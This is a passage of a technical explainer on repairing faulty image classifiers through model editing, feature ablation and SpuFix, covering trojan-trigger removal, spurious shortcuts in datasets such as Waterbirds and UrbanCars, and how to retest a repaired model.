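Here $f$ is the layer, $W'$ its new weights and $S$ the set of positions to rewrite. The vector $d$ is the main direction of the snow keys, and the matrix $C=\sum kk^\top$ summarizes the keys the layer normally receives. The search can adjust only the vector $\Lambda$. In a linear layer, the edit adds $\Lambda$ to the output, scaled by the key's dot product with $C^{-1}d$.

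The matrix $C$ limits how much the edit changes ordinary pictures. Suppose that keys have two entries, that $C$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, that snow gives the key $d=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and that an ordinary key is $(10,\,0)$. If the edit scored each key by its dot product with $d$ alone, the ordinary key would score 6 and the snow key 1, so the edit would change ordinary pictures more than snowy ones. With $C^{-1}d=(0.006,\,0.8)$ instead, the ordinary key scores 0.06 and the snow key 0.64.

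Santurkar and colleagues edited a VGG16 classifier using one photograph of a police van and a copy with the road covered in a snow texture. They tested it on about 130 real photographs of seven other classes on snow, including school buses and motor scooters. The edit lowered the error rate on these photographs. Fine-tuning on the same pair did not, whether they retrained only the edited layer or the later layers too.

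Santurkar and colleagues also checked 246 ImageNet test pictures that contained snow. Accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three pictures. They warn that the edit would be a mistake if the model had to recognise a class for which snow is essential.

Their other test used the handwritten "iPod" labels that fool CLIP. They edited one layer to treat the word "iPod" as blank paper, using a photograph of a labelled teapot and a copy in which a white patch hid the word. The edit corrected every error the labels caused on six kinds of object. Fine-tuning one layer corrected only some of these errors. Fine-tuning the later layers as well corrected most, but the model then associated other pictures with "teapot" and recognised fewer real iPods. The test covered only one word, so it does not show that the edited model would ignore other labels, such as "pizza".

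To test many more edits, they wrote a program that finds a concept in existing pictures, such as wheels, and repaints it in another style, such as wood. They counted only pictures that the model had classified correctly before the repainting, and measured the share of the new errors that each repair removed:

$$\frac{N_{\text{before}}-N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}}}$$

The score is negative if the repair causes more errors than it fixes. With three pairs from one class, editing also reduced errors in other classes, often by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the class the pairs came from but usually caused more errors than it fixed in the others. Both methods had to keep the loss of overall accuracy to 0.25% or less.

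### Choosing the layer to edit

Santurkar and colleagues used a late layer for both real-world tests. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, found that the best layer depends on the model and the fault, so they choose it by feature attribution. They start with a faulty picture $\tilde x$, such as one with a trojan's trigger, and a cleaned copy $x$. For activation $i$ in layer $l$, they calculate

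$$M_i^l=\big(f_l(x)_i-f_l(\tilde x)_i\big)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\hat x)}{\partial f_l(\hat x)_i}\,d\alpha,\qquad \hat x=\tilde x+\alpha(x-\tilde x)$$

This estimates how much of the change in the model's answer passes through that activation as the picture gradually changes from faulty to clean. The total should be about the same for every layer, so the layers can be compared. A rank-one edit can use only part of this, so the method multiplies each layer's scores by the editing direction $C^{-1}k^*$ and edits the layer with the largest result. It then measures the fault again and may choose a different layer for the next edit. It stops when the fault is nearly gone or the loss in accuracy reaches a set limit, which was 3% for trojans.

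Yang and colleagues checked the method's choice of layer by editing each layer separately and comparing the results. The method had picked the best layer in four of five ResNet-18s, four of five ResNet-34s and one of two EfficientNet-B4s. This is promising, but twelve networks are too few to estimate the success rate reliably.

For the trojan tests, they trained ResNet-18s to give a fixed wrong answer whenever a picture contained a half-transparent logo.

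| Repair | Pairs of pictures | CIFAR-10: trigger works | CIFAR-10: accuracy | ImageNet: trigger works | ImageNet: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.94% | 93.67% | 87.24% | 69.05% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 13.22% | 91.58% | 21.86% | 68.42% |
| Editing the last convolutional layer | 1 | 2.57% | 92.93% | 3.01% | 67.87% |
| Editing the chosen layers | 1 | 1.34% | 93.65% | 1.61% | 66.77% |
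| Editing the chosen layers | 20 | 0.26% | 93.61% | 0.12% | 68.84% |

One pair was enough to disable the trigger, but the edit lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, or about 1,100 of the 50,000 validation pictures. Editing only the last layer halved that loss. With 20 pairs the loss almost disappeared, so 20 pairs are better than one if an engineer can clean that many pictures.

They also planted a spurious feature by adding the logo to half of the training pictures in one CIFAR-10 class. The model was then 5.58 percentage points more accurate on test pictures with the logo than on those without. Editing reduced this gap to 1.86 points with one pair and 0.12 with 20. In a similar test on ImageNet, the gap fell from 10.41 points to 2.08 with 20 pairs. The ImageNet figures are consistent with a test set of 48 pictures, so the gap probably fell from five pictures to one.

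Results on real faults were more mixed. In a collection of skin photographs, some benign lesions have coloured patches beside them, and a classifier had learned to use the patches. Yang and colleagues covered the patches in ten photographs with skin copied from elsewhere. After the edit, overall accuracy rose from 79% to 80%, and the accuracy gap between pictures with and without patches fell from 26 points to 1.5. The gap narrowed because accuracy on pictures with patches fell from 87.5% to 62.5%, while accuracy on pictures without them stayed at about 61%. The edit removed the shortcut but didn't make the classifier any better at recognising lesions.

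On Waterbirds, ten pairs raised worst-group accuracy from 62.90% to 69.18%. Group DRO reached only 63.60% in the same experiment, far below what other researchers report with a larger network. Last-layer retraining has done much better than any of these, so an engineer with enough labelled pictures of the rare groups should try it before editing the model.

### Switching a feature off

SpuFix, the correction that Neuhaus and colleagues proposed for ImageNet classifiers, changes only the class scores. It uses their split of the score for class $k$ into terms $a_l(x)$, one for each direction along which the training pictures vary, and subtracts the positive part of the terms for spurious features:

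$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x)=f_k(x)-\sum_{l\in\mathcal S_k}\max\{a_l(x),\,0\}$$

The set $\mathcal S_k$ contains the spurious directions for class $k$. After the correction, a bird feeder can no longer add more than its average contribution to the "hummingbird" score. But the formula keeps negative terms, so the classifier may still give a hummingbird a lower score when the picture has no feeder.

Neuhaus and colleagues had found the directions in a robust ResNet-50. To correct another classifier, they look for the matching direction $b_l$ in its last layer before the class scores:

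$$b_l\;\propto\sum_{s\in I_k}\big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s)-\bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\,a_l(x_s)$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of training pictures of the class, $\tilde\psi_k(x_s)$ holds the other classifier's contributions to the class score for picture $x_s$, and $\bar{\tilde\psi}_k$ is their average. Pictures with a prominent feeder get a large positive weight, and those without one usually get a negative weight. The sum therefore points towards whatever distinguishes the feeder pictures in the other network. This needs no new labels or retraining, and it also works on vision transformers.

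*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a way to remove a feature inside the network. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a vision transformer. For a photograph with a known spurious feature, they traced the class score backwards and kept the three most important features in each layer. In a picture of a freight car, the "freight car" feature drew on features for graffiti, containers and wheels. For each of their seven classes, they needed only one photograph to choose which spurious feature to switch off.

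The table compares this repair with SpuFix. The last column uses the same measure as Spurious ImageNet, on which a perfect score is 1.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Real object scores above spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature per class switched off | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

Switching off one feature did almost as well as SpuFix, which analyses all the training pictures of a class. The small drop in overall accuracy could hide a much larger drop on the seven repaired classes, which have only 350 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. If all the damage fell on those classes, an overall drop of 0.001 would mean that the repair made the model misclassify about one in seven of their pictures. An engineer should therefore measure accuracy on the repaired classes separately.

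Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, switched off whole groups of features in CLIP. They sorted pictures by whether the unwanted cue was present and selected every feature $j$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{cue}}[f_j(x)]>\mathbb{E}_{\text{no cue}}[f_j(x)]+\tau$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the feature's activation and $\tau$ is a threshold that they tuned on validation pictures. Setting these features to zero helped slightly with spurious correlations. When CLIP judged gender on CelebA, with blond hair as the spurious cue, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.78% to 81.11%. These percentages match a group of 180 photographs, which would make the gain six photographs, and it comes from the best of 12 layers. On Waterbirds the best layer raised worst-group accuracy only from 22.43% to 24.61%. When the researchers let the other groups lose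 up to 4% in accuracy, the figures rose to 86.67% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds.

The method did better against misleading words in pictures. Joseph and colleagues compared pictures with and without added words and switched off 495 of the 49,152 features in CLIP's last layer. Accuracy on three collections of pictures with misleading words rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Unlike the "iPod" edit, this change does not target a single word. However, it lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points (about 350 validation pictures) and could harm a product that needs to read signs.

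### The retest

The retest should start with the inputs that first revealed the failure, because further tests are pointless if these still fail. Passing them proves little, since the engineer designed the repair around them. Separate counts of the pictures the repair fixed and the pictures it broke are more useful than the difference alone.

The next test should use new inputs that fit the same description but come from a source the repair did not use. For example, Santurkar and colleagues edited with a snow texture and tested on real snow. Yang and colleagues did something similar with a trigger that worked in several positions. They edited the model with one picture that had the trigger at the bottom right, then tested the trigger in three other positions. Its success rate there fell from more than 99% before the edit to less than 10% after it.

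The engineer should also run the old model on the fresh pictures, because if it already handles them well, testing the new model on them can't show whether the repair worked. If the old model fails on 25 of 100 fresh pictures, a drop to five would be convincing evidence of a repair. For an error as rare as calling a fly on a flower a bee, the engineer would need thousands of pictures to measure an improvement.

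After that, the engineer should check accuracy on the ordinary test set (clean accuracy), both overall and for each class the repair could affect. For a bird feeder repair, those classes would be "hummingbird" and any class whose pictures often contain feeders or flowers.

### Other subgroups and the Whac-A-Mole problem

A repair can also make a model rely more on a different shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to measure this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each picture shows a car against a background with another object beside it, and the model must classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the car type 95% of the time. A matching object could be a fire hydrant beside a sedan or a cow beside a truck.

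They then applied standard repairs with labels for only one of the two shortcuts. The last three columns of the table show how many percentage points accuracy on unusual pictures is below or above the average.

| Training method | Labelled shortcut | Average accuracy | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Object | 97.6% | −15.4 | −11.0 | −68.8 |
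| Last-layer retraining | Object | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Equal-sized groups | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Equal-sized groups | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Equal-sized groups | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

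The first row used the labels only to decide when to stop training. The "equal-sized groups" method discards training pictures until every labelled group is the same size. With object labels alone, this leaves about a tenth of the data. The object no longer predicts the type of car, but the background still matches the type of car 95% of the time, so the model relies on the background instead. Accuracy on pictures with an unusual background fell from 82.2% to 32.9%, worse than guessing between two classes. An engineer who retested only pictures with unusual objects would have missed this drop and concluded that the repair was a complete success.

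Small accuracy gaps can also be misleading. When both shortcuts were labeled, training on equal-sized groups gave smaller gaps than Group DRO, but it kept only about 1% of the training pictures and was less accurate in every group. On the hardest pictures, where both cues were unusual, it scored 64.8%, while Group DRO scored 75.2%. The retest should therefore report each group's accuracy as well as the gaps.

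Methods that infer the groups from the model's mistakes, such as just train twice, can accidentally increase the model's reliance on one shortcut while reducing its reliance on another. On UrbanCars, the model learned to use the background first and the object later. When Li and colleagues collected its mistakes after one pass over the data, the background gap shrank from 15.3 points to 8.1, and the object gap grew from 11.2 to 13.3. When they collected the mistakes after two passes, the background gap grew to 23.3 and the object gap shrank to 5.3.

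The effect was much weaker on ImageNet. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures reduced the model's reliance on texture but increased its reliance on watermarks. Adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points before retraining and 36 points after, a difference of three of the 50 validation pictures of cartons. UrbanCars has two strong shortcuts by design, so it probably overstates how much a typical repair strengthens another cue.

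Li and colleagues also proposed Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture. A classifier estimates which kind of change a new picture contains, and the last layers are weighted accordingly. On UrbanCars, this left gaps of 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points with 96.7% average accuracy. However, the method requires someone to list the shortcuts first. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that real data contain several shortcuts and that any set of corrective edits covers only some of them.

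An engineer can find out which cue a repaired model still uses by changing one cue at a time in the same picture. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does this with UrbanCars. One copy of each picture has a new background but the same car and object in the same positions. Another copy lacks the object, and a third has both changes. The third copy is needed because a model may still work after losing either cue but fail after losing both. In the first row of the table, the two separate gaps add up to 26.4 points, but the gap with both cues unusual is 68.8 points.

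### A new search on the repaired model

The last step is to search the repaired model for failures again, with at least as much effort as the first search. Rerunning the old attacks is not enough, because the engineer optimised them for the old weights. A patch that no longer works may have depended on some detail that the repair happened to change, and a newly optimised patch showing the same object may work as well as the old one did before the repair.

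The search should also cover other ways the model could reach the same wrong answer. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that the usual tests check whether a model avoids known shortcuts, but not whether it relies on relevant features instead. It warns that removing one shortcut can lead a model to use others that nobody has identified. No search can rule this out completely because, as *Peel, Don't Whack* explains, two causal explanations can fit the same training data but imply that different features will remain reliable elsewhere.

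A repair has worked if fresh inputs fail much less often, no other group gets worse by more than the engineer decided in advance to accept, and the weakness is harder to trigger in a new search. On UrbanCars, Group DRO with both labels raised accuracy on the hardest pictures from 28.4% to 75.2%, so it meets the first two conditions if a loss of 6 points in average accuracy is acceptable. Using equal-sized groups with only object labels moved the failure from unusual objects to unusual backgrounds, and accuracy on the hardest pictures barely changed, from 28.8% to 30.7%.

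The class "carton" shows why the search after a repair has to start again from the wrong label and look for other inputs that produce it. An engineer could repair the mistake that SNAFUE found with cats and envelopes, but the model might still use Chinese watermarks as a cue and label a watermarked goldfish "carton". Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have such a watermark across the middle, but none of the validation pictures do, so the ordinary test set cannot reveal the problem. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation picture, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.
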